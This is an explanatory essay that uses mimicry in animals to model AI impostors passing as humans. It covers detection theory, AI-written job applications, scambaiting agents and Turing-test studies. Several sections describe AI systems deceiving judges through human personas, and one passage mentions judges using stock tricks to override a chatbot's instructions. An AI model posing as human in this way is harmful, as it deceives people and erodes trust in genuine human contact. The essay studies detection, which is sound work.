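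One possible explanation is that bees learn to tell the flowers apart so well that frequency matters little. In the running example, a receiver with a d′ of 4 accepts 98% of humans when one in ten strangers is an impostor, and still accepts 94% when one in two is. But this explanation is only a guess, because Russell and colleagues interpret their result as contrary to signal detection theory. Frequency dependence is well supported where mistakes are serious, and less so where a mistake does little harm, as when a bee visits an empty flower.

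### When a mimic is too rare to guard against

If mimics do worse as they multiply, they do best when rare, and receivers may then have no good reason to defend themselves. Biologists call this the rare-enemy effect.

Suppose a receiver could expose every impostor with a check that costs s per stranger. Without the check it accepts everybody and loses p · c per stranger on average. The check is worth making only if

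p · c > s

With c = 5 and s = 0.1, the receiver should tolerate impostors until they exceed 2% of strangers. Below that level, impostors fool the receiver, but it would lose more by checking.

Lehtonen (2014), in *Sexual deception*, modelled a related case, in which a mimic exploits an insect's search for a mate. The model includes the density of mimics, the harm from being fooled and the cost of producing the mimicry. It predicts that accurate mimics can exploit undiscriminating receivers indefinitely under a wide range of conditions. An insect that became choosy would escape a few deceptions but might pass up real mates.

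This effect depends on how often each receiver meets an impostor. If an operator contacts a million people once each, the scam is very common overall but rare in any one person's experience. Cheney and Côté's finding about reefs with many victims may be an example of this. Because software makes it so easy to contact people, operators can spread their attempts across so many people that few learn from experience, and people then depend on warnings from those who have already been fooled.

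### What happens when an attempt costs almost nothing

Let k be the operator's cost per attempt, including computing, accounts, any human labour and any expected legal penalty. Let v be what the operator gains when a receiver accepts an impostor, and let a be the share of impostors that receivers accept. An attempt then earns a · v − k on average.

If that is positive, operators make more attempts. The share of impostors rises, receivers become stricter and a falls. If it is negative, some operators give up and a recovers. The process settles where

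a = k / v

The acceptance rate for impostors therefore depends only on the operators' costs and gains, not on how well receivers can spot impostors. Receivers' skill determines how many impostors it takes to push acceptance down to that rate, and how many humans receivers reject in the process.

To see this, suppose k/v = 0.01, so that receivers end up accepting 1% of impostors. On a bell curve, 1% of cases lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Impostors average a suspicion score of d′, so the threshold must be at d′ − 2.33. With d′ = 2 that is −0.33, and 37% of humans score below it. The threshold formula can then be solved for p:

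(1 − p)b / (pc) = e^(d′x − d′²/2) = e^(−2.65) ≈ 0.07

With b = 1 and c = 5, p is about 74%. The same steps give the rest of this table.

| k/v | Impostors among strangers, d′ = 2 | Humans accepted, d′ = 2 | Impostors among strangers, d′ = 0.27 | Humans accepted, d′ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 10% | 90% | 19% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 42% | 64% | 23% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 37% | 27% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 93% | 14% | 31% | 0.2% |

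When k/v falls from 0.24 to 0.01, impostors rise from 10% to 74% of the strangers that a receiver with good discrimination meets, and the share of humans it accepts falls from 90% to 37%. The receiver with poor discrimination flips, as before, and meets far fewer impostors, about 27%, but accepts only 2% of humans. A low share of impostors could therefore mean that receivers reject nearly all strangers.

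The number of successful deceptions hardly changes as k/v falls. At d′ = 2 and k/v = 0.24, impostors make about 11 attempts for every 100 real people, and 2.7 succeed. At k/v = 0.01, they make about 284 attempts, and 2.8 succeed. But the number of real people turned away rises from 10 in 100 to 63. The number of victims is therefore a poor guide to both how common impostors are and how much harm they do.

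Frequency dependence still limits impostors, but by lowering trust in everyone. *Cleaner wrasse mimics inflict higher costs on their models* reports a similar effect on reefs, where young cleaner wrasse cleaned less when mimic blennies were around, and less still when the blennies were more aggressive. Larger fish made fewer visits to cleaning stations where blennies attacked often, so the real cleaners there had fewer fish to clean.

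### What the model assumes

The model assumes free entry, meaning that anyone who could profit from another attempt can make one. Animals can't multiply on demand, and their numbers depend on much besides how well a disguise works. *The Effect of Predator Population Dynamics on Batesian Mimicry Complexes* (Kikuchi, Barfield and colleagues, 2022) shows that population changes can reverse the standard prediction that extra prey of other kinds help mimics by giving predators something else to eat. In the paper's model, the extra prey also supported more predators, which harmed the mimics.

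A platform can restrict entry deliberately by capping accounts or messages. Suppose a cap holds impostors at 10% of strangers while the cost of an attempt falls to 1% of the value of a success (k/v = 0.01). Receivers with a d′ of 2 can still accept 90% of humans, but they also accept 24% of impostors. Each attempt then earns, on average, 24 times what it costs, which gives operators a strong incentive to get around the cap.

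The ratio k/v determines the impostors' share of strangers, not their number. If constant rejection drives away half of the real people, about half of the impostors should leave too. The channel can therefore empty out without a change in the proportion of impostors.

The model also assumes that receivers judge everyone by one shared cue, the suspicion score. If some people have another mark of trustworthiness that is hard to copy, such as a long record of finished work, receivers can go on trusting them. Then only people without such a mark lose receivers' trust, and many of them are newcomers.

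The model keeps sensitivity (d′) fixed, but sensitivity may change as mimics become more common. *Predator decision-making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems*, by Sun and Ke, models predators whose perception of the resemblance depends on how common each kind of prey is. In that model, mimics were more abundant and the system was more stable when the resemblance was only moderate.

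Finally, receivers have to learn. If they don't, acceptance doesn't fall towards k/v, and impostors multiply until they run short of people worth fooling. The rare-enemy effect makes this a real possibility for scams that most people meet only once.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

AI has already made one signal in a large market easy to produce, the tailored cover letter. Employers used to learn something from a letter clearly written for their job, because writing one took effort. In this market, the receiver is the employer, the original is a letter from someone who has read the advertisement and thought about the work, and the mimics are human applicants who use AI to imitate that effort.

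In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short contracts. Their data cover about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score application letters from 0 to 18, giving most weight to how well a letter fitted the particular job.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising a letter's score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Applicants then spent an average of only about a minute and a half reading the post and writing the letter. But those who spent longer wrote better-fitted letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

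In April 2023 the platform added a tool that writes the letter in one click. Letters written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. By 2024 a better letter was worth about $15, down from $26, and its score no longer predicted how well the job would go. Among letters written with the tool, those that took more time had lower scores.

The average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and each application's chance of winning fell to 45% of its earlier level. Nearly all of that fall came from crowding, since employers still filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, although it resembles the falling acceptance rate in the entry-cost model. Employers also gave the letters less weight, which is better evidence of lost trust.

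Galdin and Silbert also estimate that the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation in which letters carry no information, not from observed hiring. Employers in the simulation neither gain nor lose much, because they hire weaker workers but pay lower wages.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looked more closely at the letter-writing tool, using 5.8 million applications on the same platform over eight months of 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans had access, and employers couldn't see who had used it. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Some of those may have come from other AI software, but applicants who still wrote their own letters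 probably lost much of the benefit of tailoring them too.

The drop began within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work, as one would expect if receivers learn from experience. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, but the correlation between employers' responses and applicants' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the platform, rose by 22%. Employers had reputation as a second cue, and relying on it helps established workers but makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

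Members could also send only a limited number of applications each month: six if they had free accounts and 100 if they paid $8.95. Without those limits, they might have sent even more.

*Labor market signals* (2026), another study of AI-written cover letters, found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most but didn't win them more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that AI was in use, they valued good human-written letters more. A genuine signal may therefore become more valuable when copies are easy to make, if receivers can still recognise it.

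In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests for the more valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first tenth of the work before offering the full contract. A trial contract limits c, the damage from a bad choice. A live test raises k, the entry cost, and in the entry-cost model the benefit depends on how well receivers discriminate. Raising k/v from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the share of humans accepted from 37% to 64% at d′ = 2, but only from 2% to 8% at d′ = 0.27. A live test is more useful if it also raises d′ by showing the employer something that is hard for an impostor to fake, though honest applicants must spend time on it too.

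## How imitators and the imitated change each other over time

The entry-cost model kept sensitivity, d′, fixed, but sensitivity changes over longer periods. A mimic that looks more like the original fools more receivers, so mimics tend to become more like the original. If the original is harmed when receivers confuse the two, it can gain by becoming less like the mimic, which biologists call chase-away evolution. If both change at the same speed, mimics can keep changing without becoming harder to detect.

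### When moving away pays

The original often gains little by evolving to look less like its mimic. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, point out that many theoretical models predict this kind of evolution, called chase-away, but that mimics should usually be under more pressure to resemble originals than originals are to look different. A coral snake with unusual rings might look less like a kingsnake, but predators avoid the rings they know, so they would be more likely to attack the unusual snake. At the time, Kikuchi and Pfennig knew of no study that had convincingly shown an original evolving away from its mimic in nature.

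Brood parasitism largely removes this obstacle, because the receiver is the host bird, who laid the eggs being imitated. Once she has learned what her own eggs look like, she can recognise them even if they look unlike any other female's.

If someone has an odd way of writing, their friends recognise it, and an impostor who writes in an ordinary way stands out. But a newcomer who writes oddly to strangers is like a coral snake with unusual rings. The strangers judge by what they expect of people in general, and may take the oddness as a sign of AI. Writing less like AI therefore helps mainly among people who already know each other.

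Some of the best field evidence for chase-away comes from the cuckoo finch and its host, the prinia. In *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) compared photographs of 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid in southern Zambia between 1970 and 2020. They scored the complexity of each egg's pattern from features including the number of markings and their variation in size and direction. Prinia eggs are more complex than cuckoo finch eggs, and prinias tend to reject eggs that differ from their own in complexity. If chase-away is occurring, prinia eggs should therefore become more complex over time to stay ahead of the finches' eggs, which should also become more complex to catch up.

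Egg complexity rose by roughly 0.5% a year, and Dixit and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate between the two species. The match between the species did not detectably improve. Using only an egg's complexity, a statistical classifier named the right species for 72% of eggs from 1970–2002 and 70% of eggs from 2012–2020, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Both figures correspond to a d′ of a little over 1, if we treat the two species' scores as bell curves of equal width.

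The finches' eggs may still be slowly catching up with the prinias' in complexity. The central estimate is that their complexity grew about 0.4% a year faster, but the early sample includes only 34 finch eggs, and one of the confidence intervals for the difference only just includes zero. Even at that rate, the finches would need more than a century to close the gap, since prinia eggs were about 58% more complex.

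The study is also correlational, so something else could have changed both species' eggs. Dixit and colleagues think predators and climate are unlikely causes. The main predators at the site are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and heat, and a warming climate should favour eggs with fewer markings, because markings absorb heat.

### Egg signatures

Hosts can also escape a mimic by becoming different from one another. A signature is a trait that stays constant within one individual but differs between individuals, so no single copy matches every host. For example, each female fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird, lays one type of egg all her life, but the eggs of different females range from white to reddish-brown and from plain to heavily blotched.

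The African cuckoo lays in drongo nests, and its eggs vary over the same range as the drongos' eggs. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, calculated that a drongo could not distinguish the average background colours of the two species' eggs. When they gave a classifier measurements of colour and pattern, it correctly identified only 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs. The researchers occasionally overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

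Lund and colleagues tested which eggs drongos reject by replacing one of a female's eggs with another drongo's in 114 trials. Where possible they chose a similar-looking egg, because drongos would have rejected nearly all eggs picked at random. Within four days the drongos had rejected 76 of the foreign eggs and kept 38. In six trials they lost an egg of their own, and in four of those they kept the foreign one. The best predictor of rejection was the total difference in pattern across five measurements. This makes sense if no single feature reliably distinguishes a cuckoo's egg, and a drongo has to notice whichever feature is wrong.

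Lund and colleagues then used these results to simulate 1,000 cases in which a random cuckoo laid in a random drongo's nest, and found that the drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. If every drongo instead laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, the drongos would reject only 35.9%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the variety of the drongos' eggs.

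Egg rejection by drongos is predicted to leave the cuckoo with very few young. If a female lays 20 eggs a year, drongos would accept about 1.26 of them. Only about a fifth of drongo nests survive to fledging, so she would produce about 0.25 young a year, or one every four years. A common cuckoo that lays as many eggs would produce about 5.4 young a year.

These numbers are rough, since the simulation used only 28 cuckoo eggs and the rejection rule explained about 30% of the variation in how drongos responded. African cuckoos also remain fairly common, which is surprising if they breed so slowly. Lund and colleagues suggest that the cuckoos may live long enough to make up for it, or that drongos elsewhere may be less well defended.

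The drongo's defence works because a perfect copy of a group can be a poor copy of any one member. Suppose eggs have four features, such as colour and spot size, and each feature has three equally common variants that combine independently. There are then 3⁴ = 81 types of egg. A cuckoo population that lays all 81 types in the same proportions as its host is a perfect copy of the group, and no classifier could tell the two species apart. Yet a random cuckoo egg matches a particular female's eggs in every feature with a probability of only

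(1/3)⁴ = 1/81

The signature works less well if a female's own eggs vary, because she then has to tolerate some differences or she will throw out her own. If she allows a mismatch in one feature, the chance that she accepts a cuckoo egg rises from 1 in 81 to 1 in 9. It also works less well if the features always go together. If colour predicts spot size and everything else, there are only three types of egg, and a third of cuckoo eggs match.

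A good signature should therefore be consistent across one female's eggs and combine features in ways that vary unpredictably from female to female. Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, looked for both traits in 25 species of African warblers and weavers. Parasitised species tended to have one or the other. Once one defence works, few parasites succeed, so there may be little pressure to evolve the second. Caves and colleagues also cite studies of host birds that people introduced to places without their parasites. Over 100 to 200 years, these birds' eggs became less consistent and less distinctive.

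A language model trained on millions of people's writing is in much the same position as the cuckoo population. It can imitate people in general very well and still sound nothing like a particular friend. A receiver who knows the friend can use that signature to check whether a sender is who it claims to be. Signatures do little to show whether an unknown sender is human, because the receiver has nothing to compare the message with.

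Unlike a cuckoo, an AI agent can study its target before making contact and tailor its copy to what it finds. A signature that anyone can observe gives little protection against such an impostor, which is why passwords and credentials rely on something the impostor can't observe.

### Why poor copies survive

Many mimics are poor copies, which is puzzling if better copies fool more receivers. Kikuchi and Pfennig reviewed 11 possible explanations. One is that humans can see the flaws but they don't matter to the receiver. For example, coral snakes and scarlet kingsnakes have the same three colours in a different order, but predators probably pay no attention to the order.

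Some hoverflies resemble wasps closely and others hardly at all. To see whether birds miss the differences, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) scanned real flies and wasps, blended the scans on a computer and printed the results in colour (*Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*). This let them test insects that don't exist, such as one that is 75% wasp and 25% fly.

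Taylor and colleagues tested wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge, England, using covered dishes with a printed insect on each lid. For three weeks, dishes marked with a fly held a mealworm and dishes marked with a wasp were empty. The researchers then added dishes marked with blends of the two insects, all holding a mealworm. After about ten days, the birds were opening every kind of blend before the wasps, including those that were 75% wasp. They opened those later than the blends that were half wasp or less, so a closer resemblance still gave some protection. But because the birds could tell all the blends from wasps, poor eyesight can't explain why birds spare crude mimics.

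To find out which traits matter, Taylor and colleagues tested 30 newly hatched chicks in the laboratory, varying colour, size, shape and pattern separately. The chicks pecked at everything but hesitated longer over the wasps, for a median of 1.28 seconds compared with 0.86 for the flies. Colour had the strongest effect. Size also seemed to matter, although the insects differed in length by 2 mm at most. Shape and pattern had weaker effects. A mimic with the right colours may therefore lose little protection if its pattern is wrong.

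Praying mantises, crab spiders and jumping spiders were easier to fool than birds. Mantises and crab spiders treated an insect that was half wasp much like a real wasp, while jumping spiders did so only when it was 75% wasp. Taylor and colleagues trained these animals by giving them a bad experience with the wasp, and tested only eight mantises and nine jumping spiders, so the comparison with birds is loose. Still, a hoverfly that mostly has to avoid mantises is under less selection to look more like a wasp than one that has to avoid great tits.

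Receivers may also stop trying to tell the difference. In another experiment by Taylor and colleagues, wild birds faced many blends of two wasp species. The birds were choosy at first but became less so over about ten days. The team suggests that the birds found the insects so hard to tell apart that they were less motivated to try.

Relaxed selection is the explanation for imperfect mimicry with the most support in Kikuchi and Pfennig's review. When attacking an original is very harmful to predators, they avoid anything that looks even remotely like one, so a crude mimic survives about as well as a perfect one. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested this on 30 staff and students at the University of Lincoln. The volunteers saw blue and yellow patterns on a screen and gained a point for each mimic they attacked. If they attacked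 an original, they lost a point and a wristband gave some a mild electric shock and others only a vibration. The volunteers who received shocks spared cruder mimics than those who received vibrations.

When the stakes are high, receivers are stricter, so an AI impostor needs a better disguise. Suppose a lenient receiver accepts strangers whose suspicion scores are below 2, and a strict one accepts only those with scores below 0. Crude impostors have an average score of 1, while perfect copies have an average of 0, the same as humans.

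| Receiver | Crude impostors accepted | Perfect copies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84% | 98% |
| Strict | 16% | 50% |

A perfect disguise makes an impostor about three times as successful with the strict receiver, but only about 1.2 times as successful with the lenient one. We should therefore expect crude impostors to persist wherever receivers are lenient, as in casual, low-stakes chats. Their operators may have had no reason to improve them, so their crudeness doesn't show that AI can't do better.

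### Which side changes faster

Prinias have roughly kept up with cuckoo finches partly because both species change only over generations. AI models change within months, while the habits of whole human populations change much more slowly.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let g be the gap between the average human and the average AI on some trait, measured in standard deviations. Suppose each new AI model closes a share r of the gap, and humans move away by u between one model and the next. The gap stops changing when the two movements cancel, so that r · g = u, or

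g = u / r

If each new model closes 5% of the gap between the human and AI averages, humans can keep the gap at one standard deviation by shifting 0.05 standard deviations each time. They would have to shift by 0.9 if each model closes 90% of it, so nearly everybody would need to change how they write or speak every few months. If people pick up phrases from chatbots, they are moving toward AI instead. Humans therefore have little chance of preserving a difference in averages by moving away from AI, at least for traits that developers can measure and want to copy.

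The model leaves out traits that developers have no reason to copy or would find expensive to copy. For those traits, r may be close to zero, and a gap could last without any effort from humans. The model also treats humans as a group, whereas signatures depend on differences between individuals, which don't have to keep growing to be useful. A signature's usefulness depends on how quickly an impostor can get a sample of the person it wants to copy.

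Receivers can also be slow to adjust. According to PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It’s Venomous*, nobody has seen a coral snake in the North Carolina Sandhills since 1960, yet the scarlet kingsnakes there have come to look more like coral snakes in the decades since. David Pfennig, who studies them, has found this hard to explain. Predators may have kept avoiding the ringed pattern long after the danger had gone, and so spared the best mimics. People may similarly keep trusting a familiar voice on the phone well after voices have become easy to fake.

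Unlike predators, people don't have to wait for their instincts to adapt. They can change their rules or use AI to learn. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Moreira Tomei, 2025) describes how researchers trained an AI to find a weakness in Go programs that were stronger than any human player, then taught amateurs to exploit it. The amateurs beat the programs without becoming stronger players in general.

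### Two attempts to model the race between humans and AI

Few researchers have tried to model the race between humans and AI directly. In a thought experiment, Frisch and colleagues propose that humans and AI evolve together in three steps: something new appears, one side adapts, and the other side adapts to that adaptation. In one scenario, governments require watermarks on AI-generated media, and hackers respond by erasing the watermarks and forging them on real footage. In another, AI contestants on a dating show pose as humans and develop a private language, until a human contestant learns it and wins by working with the AIs.

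These scenarios are useful as warnings, but they assume the outcome they illustrate. The hackers succeed because the story requires a third step. Frisch and colleagues don't estimate the resources or speeds involved, so we can't use their proposal to predict which defences would fail quickly and which might last for years. Even their main real example doesn't quite fit, because they present the amateurs' exploit as the third step in a sequence that began with the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. But the exploit was aimed at later programs and was not a response to anything Lee did.

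*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) presents a more precise model, with the usual roles reversed. Scambaiters pose as victims to waste scammers' time and get them to reveal the bank accounts they use, which banks can then shut down. AI agents can now do this in bulk. The scammer is the receiver, the real victim is the original and the AI agent is the mimic.

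In each turn of a simulated conversation, the scammer sees a green, yellow or red signal and updates its belief about whether it has found a real victim. Before any adjustment for the agent's behavior, real victims give a red signal 5% of the time and AI agents 30%. A scammer who starts out 70% sure of having a real victim drops to 28% after one red signal. If mimicry halves the difference between the agent's signals and a victim's, the agent gives a red signal 17.5% of the time, and the scammer drops only to 40%. The scammer can then continue, probe or give up.

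The simulation reproduces the frequency dependence found in animals. As agents rose from 5% to 80% of a scammer's contacts, the share of agents that obtained account details fell from 39.4% to 3.5%. Scamming stopped being profitable when agents made up somewhere between 55% and 60% of contacts. The total information collected peaked when agents made up about 45% of contacts, because beyond that point scammers gave up on too many conversations.

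Satyam and colleagues also let both sides improve. When agents made up 30% of contacts, 22.9% of the agents obtained account details at the start. This fell as low as 2.4% when only the scammers' detection improved, and rose as high as 51.8% when only the agents' mimicry improved. When both improved "at the same pace", it rose to 36.7%. Satyam and colleagues conclude that the race favours the agents.

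This conclusion depends heavily on how the model sets up the race. It measures mimicry and detection on separate scales from 0 to 1, and on the path described as equal, mimicry is always ahead, at 0.25 against 0.10, then 0.50 against 0.25, then 0.75 against 0.50. The scales also have no common unit, so even equal numbers wouldn't mean equal effort. And the model assumes that detection works on signals that mimicry has already made more like a victim's, so better mimicry automatically makes better detection less valuable.

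The same equations would favour AI agents that pose as ordinary people, because the mimic has the advantage whoever operates it. That advantage comes from the equations, so the result would not be evidence that impostors will win. Satyam and colleagues present their thresholds as properties of the model, not forecasts. They used data from more than 2,600 real scambaiting conversations to shape the model and set two of its costs, but they assumed the signal probabilities.

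The simulation also leaves out chase-away, because its victims follow a fixed pattern of behaviour and never respond to being copied. That is reasonable for scam victims, who don't know they are being scammed and would be better off if the scammer mistook them for an AI and gave up. But prinias are harmed by every mistake that lets a cuckoo finch in, and people are harmed when they lose trust or work because others take them for AI. A model of these cases would have to let the originals respond.

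## How well people can tell now

People can barely tell short texts by recent AI models from texts by humans. In live chat, a well-chosen prompt can make an AI seem more human than the real person it competes with. Recorded AI speech, however, was still fairly easy to spot in 2025. These results give rough values for d′, an assumed input to the trust and entry-cost models. In several of the studies, people also missed differences that could have helped them tell AI from humans.

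### Short written answers

The most detailed evidence on text comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose d′ of 0.27 was the earlier example of poor discrimination. They collected answers to questions about eight short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding, and paired correct answers by people with correct answers by an OpenAI model. Each of 3,824 human judges read one story and one pair of answers. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's. The researchers also used AI models as judges.

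| Judge | Looking for | AI answers by | d′ as reported | d′ for a single text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | The AI | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| People | The human | GPT-4 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| People | The AI | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| People | The human | GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | The AI | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5 | The human | GPT-5 | 2.01 | 1.42 |

The last column converts the reported figures to the scale used for a receiver who judges one stranger at a time. A judge with two texts can compare their suspicion scores. If the AI's text comes first, the first score is higher than the second by d′ on average, and if it comes second, the first score is lower by d′. The two cases are therefore 2d′ apart. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the measured separation is

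2d′ / √2 = √2 · d′

Zhao and colleagues did not divide by √2, so their figures are about 1.4 times too high for a single text. Someone judging a GPT-5 answer on its own would have a d′ of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. With a threshold halfway between the averages for human and GPT-5 answers, they would misjudge 39% to 46% of each.

The figures for GPT-5 as a judge are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ for each pair from four judgments in each order, and their correction for small numbers kept any pair from scoring above about 2.56. GPT-5's average was close to that limit.

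People did better when they looked for the AI's answer than when they looked for the human's, even though identifying one also identifies the other. They may have a clearer idea of how AI writes than of how people write, but the study didn't test this.

### Missing information and unused information

People might fail to tell two texts apart because the texts don't differ in any way that reveals their source, in which case no reader could do better. They might also fail because they overlook or misinterpret differences that do reveal it.

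To find out which was happening, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to pick the human's answer using 12 features, such as length, punctuation, typing errors and repetition. It was right for 98.3% of pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% with GPT-5, so most of the information was still there, but people had become much worse at using it. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, their d′ fell by 43% when they looked for the AI and by 75% when they looked for the human.

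Part of the explanation seems to be that judges used an outdated cue. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges correctly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but judges still gave weight to length. GPT-5 used more punctuation and made fewer typing errors than people, and these were now the best cues, but judges made little use of them.

The statistical model had an important advantage over the human judges because it learned from pairs labelled with the right answer, while each judge made a single decision and had no chance to learn. The 92.5% also comes from answers to only eight stories, so the same features might work less well on emails or dating profiles.

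*Can You Spot the Bot?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a study of language and images that found an even larger gap between people and software. In a word-association task, people and AI models responded to one word with another. Human judges identified the machine's responses 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a simple trained classifier.

### Posts, essays and news

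Studies of everyday writing usually report the percentage of texts that people judged correctly. That figure can mislead because it depends on the reader's threshold as well as on d′. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers recognised 67.3% of human-written posts but only 43.0% of AI-altered posts. Readers could also answer "don't know", and they tended to assume that posts were human, so the 43.0% does not show that they did worse than guessing. Excluding the "don't know" answers, they called about half of the altered posts AI and about a quarter of the human ones. That corresponds to a d′ of nearly 0.7, which is weak but well above zero.

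Some of the altered posts came from a model told not to sound like AI. Readers recognised 44.6% of these, so the instruction did not help hide them.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5. News was harder to judge in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), where 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments about whether a human or a machine had written a text. Their average ratings of the two kinds differed by 0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They were no better at identifying text from small, freely available models than text from GPT-4o.

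### Live chat

A chat should be easier to judge than a finished text, because the judge can ask questions. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested how well students and paid online participants could judge chats. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to pick the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

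Some of the AI models received only a basic prompt, which gave background about the game and told them to convince the judge they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In the table, d′ is again on the scale for a single stranger.

| AI system | Length of chat | Judges who picked the human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 77% | 1.0 |
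| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 5 minutes | 64% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 5 minutes | 44% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 27% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 41% | −0.3 |

A negative d′ means that judges found the AI less suspicious than the humans. Judges guessing at random would have been wrong half the time, but against GPT-4.5 with a persona they were wrong 73% of the time. They must have noticed real differences between the AI and the humans, but taken the AI's traits as signs of a human.

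In that situation a stricter threshold makes matters worse. Suppose a receiver with a d′ of −0.9 rejects everyone who seems more suspicious than the average human. It would turn away 50% of humans but only 18% of impostors.

The persona probably worked because it matched what judges expected of a human. Expectations also helped ELIZA, which judges took for the human in 23% of games. Some judges said it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, while the people in the chats were not coached. A determined scammer would probably also try several personas before choosing one.

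*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 of the longer pairs of conversations. In these, the original judges had been right 68.5% of the time when the AI had no persona and 39.9% when it had one. The overall figure of 54.6% is close to chance because it averages one result above chance and one below. A commercial AI detector picked the human in 89% of the pairs, so the transcripts contained information that the judges had missed.

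More time did not noticeably help judges identify the AI. In the 15-minute version, they exchanged nearly three times as many messages and still picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, a result only marginally different from guessing.

The judges may have done worse because of the questions they chose. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, which models can imitate because people have written so much about them. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for overriding a chatbot's instructions, but few did this, and those who did may simply have been more skilful. These methods are also awkward to use on a stranger who may well be a real customer or a possible date.

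### A test in Finnish

Most of this research uses English, which dominates the text that models learn from. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. They let the model write its own prompt, based on the instructions given to the human players. Judges could ask anything, with no time limit.

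In 36 games, 17 judges picked the human, 16 picked the AI and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so they may have had moderate skill but not great skill. The test also didn't include an easy opponent like ELIZA, so it doesn't show whether the judges could have recognised a poor imitation.

The judges explained each of the 178 judgments they made during the games. When they relied on language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, they were wrong more often than right, by 35 percentage points. Many had treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. When they relied on memories, feelings and tastes, they were right more often, by 14 points, yet judges who used these personal cues were less confident in their final decisions. The categories are rough, because the two researchers initially disagreed on how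 to classify 39% of the judgments.

Group chats may still be easier to judge, at least with weaker models. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put people and small open models into three-minute, four-way conversations and reported that people were right 72% of the time. Only 17 people took part, and the paper doesn't describe the scoring clearly. But the models differed from people in obvious ways, such as writing more than three times as many words per message as people, who averaged 5.3.

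### Imitating a friend

People's friends should be harder to fool than strangers, since they know their signature. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of the researcher's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted for up to ten minutes with both the researcher and the system, without knowing which was which.

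The judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. That result is consistent with guessing, but also with a true success rate as high as 80%. In another ten rounds, the judges compared the system with a friend imitating the researcher and found the system more convincing in seven.

Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers banned unrelated personal questions, a friend's best defence against an impostor, because asking about last year's birthday present would have made the game too easy. The result is therefore better evidence about recognising a friend's style than about testing shared memories. Questions about shared memories are also a weaker test if the impostor can search ten years of messages for the answers.

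Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a study in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from someone they knew. The AI's replies did much better with strangers than with acquaintances. So knowing someone seems to help people spot an imitation, though it is unclear how much it will help as the imitations improve.

### Voice and video

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a Turing test on nine speech-to-speech systems. They recorded 28 people talking to the systems, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 people then made 2,968 judgments about these recordings, conversations between two humans, and scripts read by synthetic voices.

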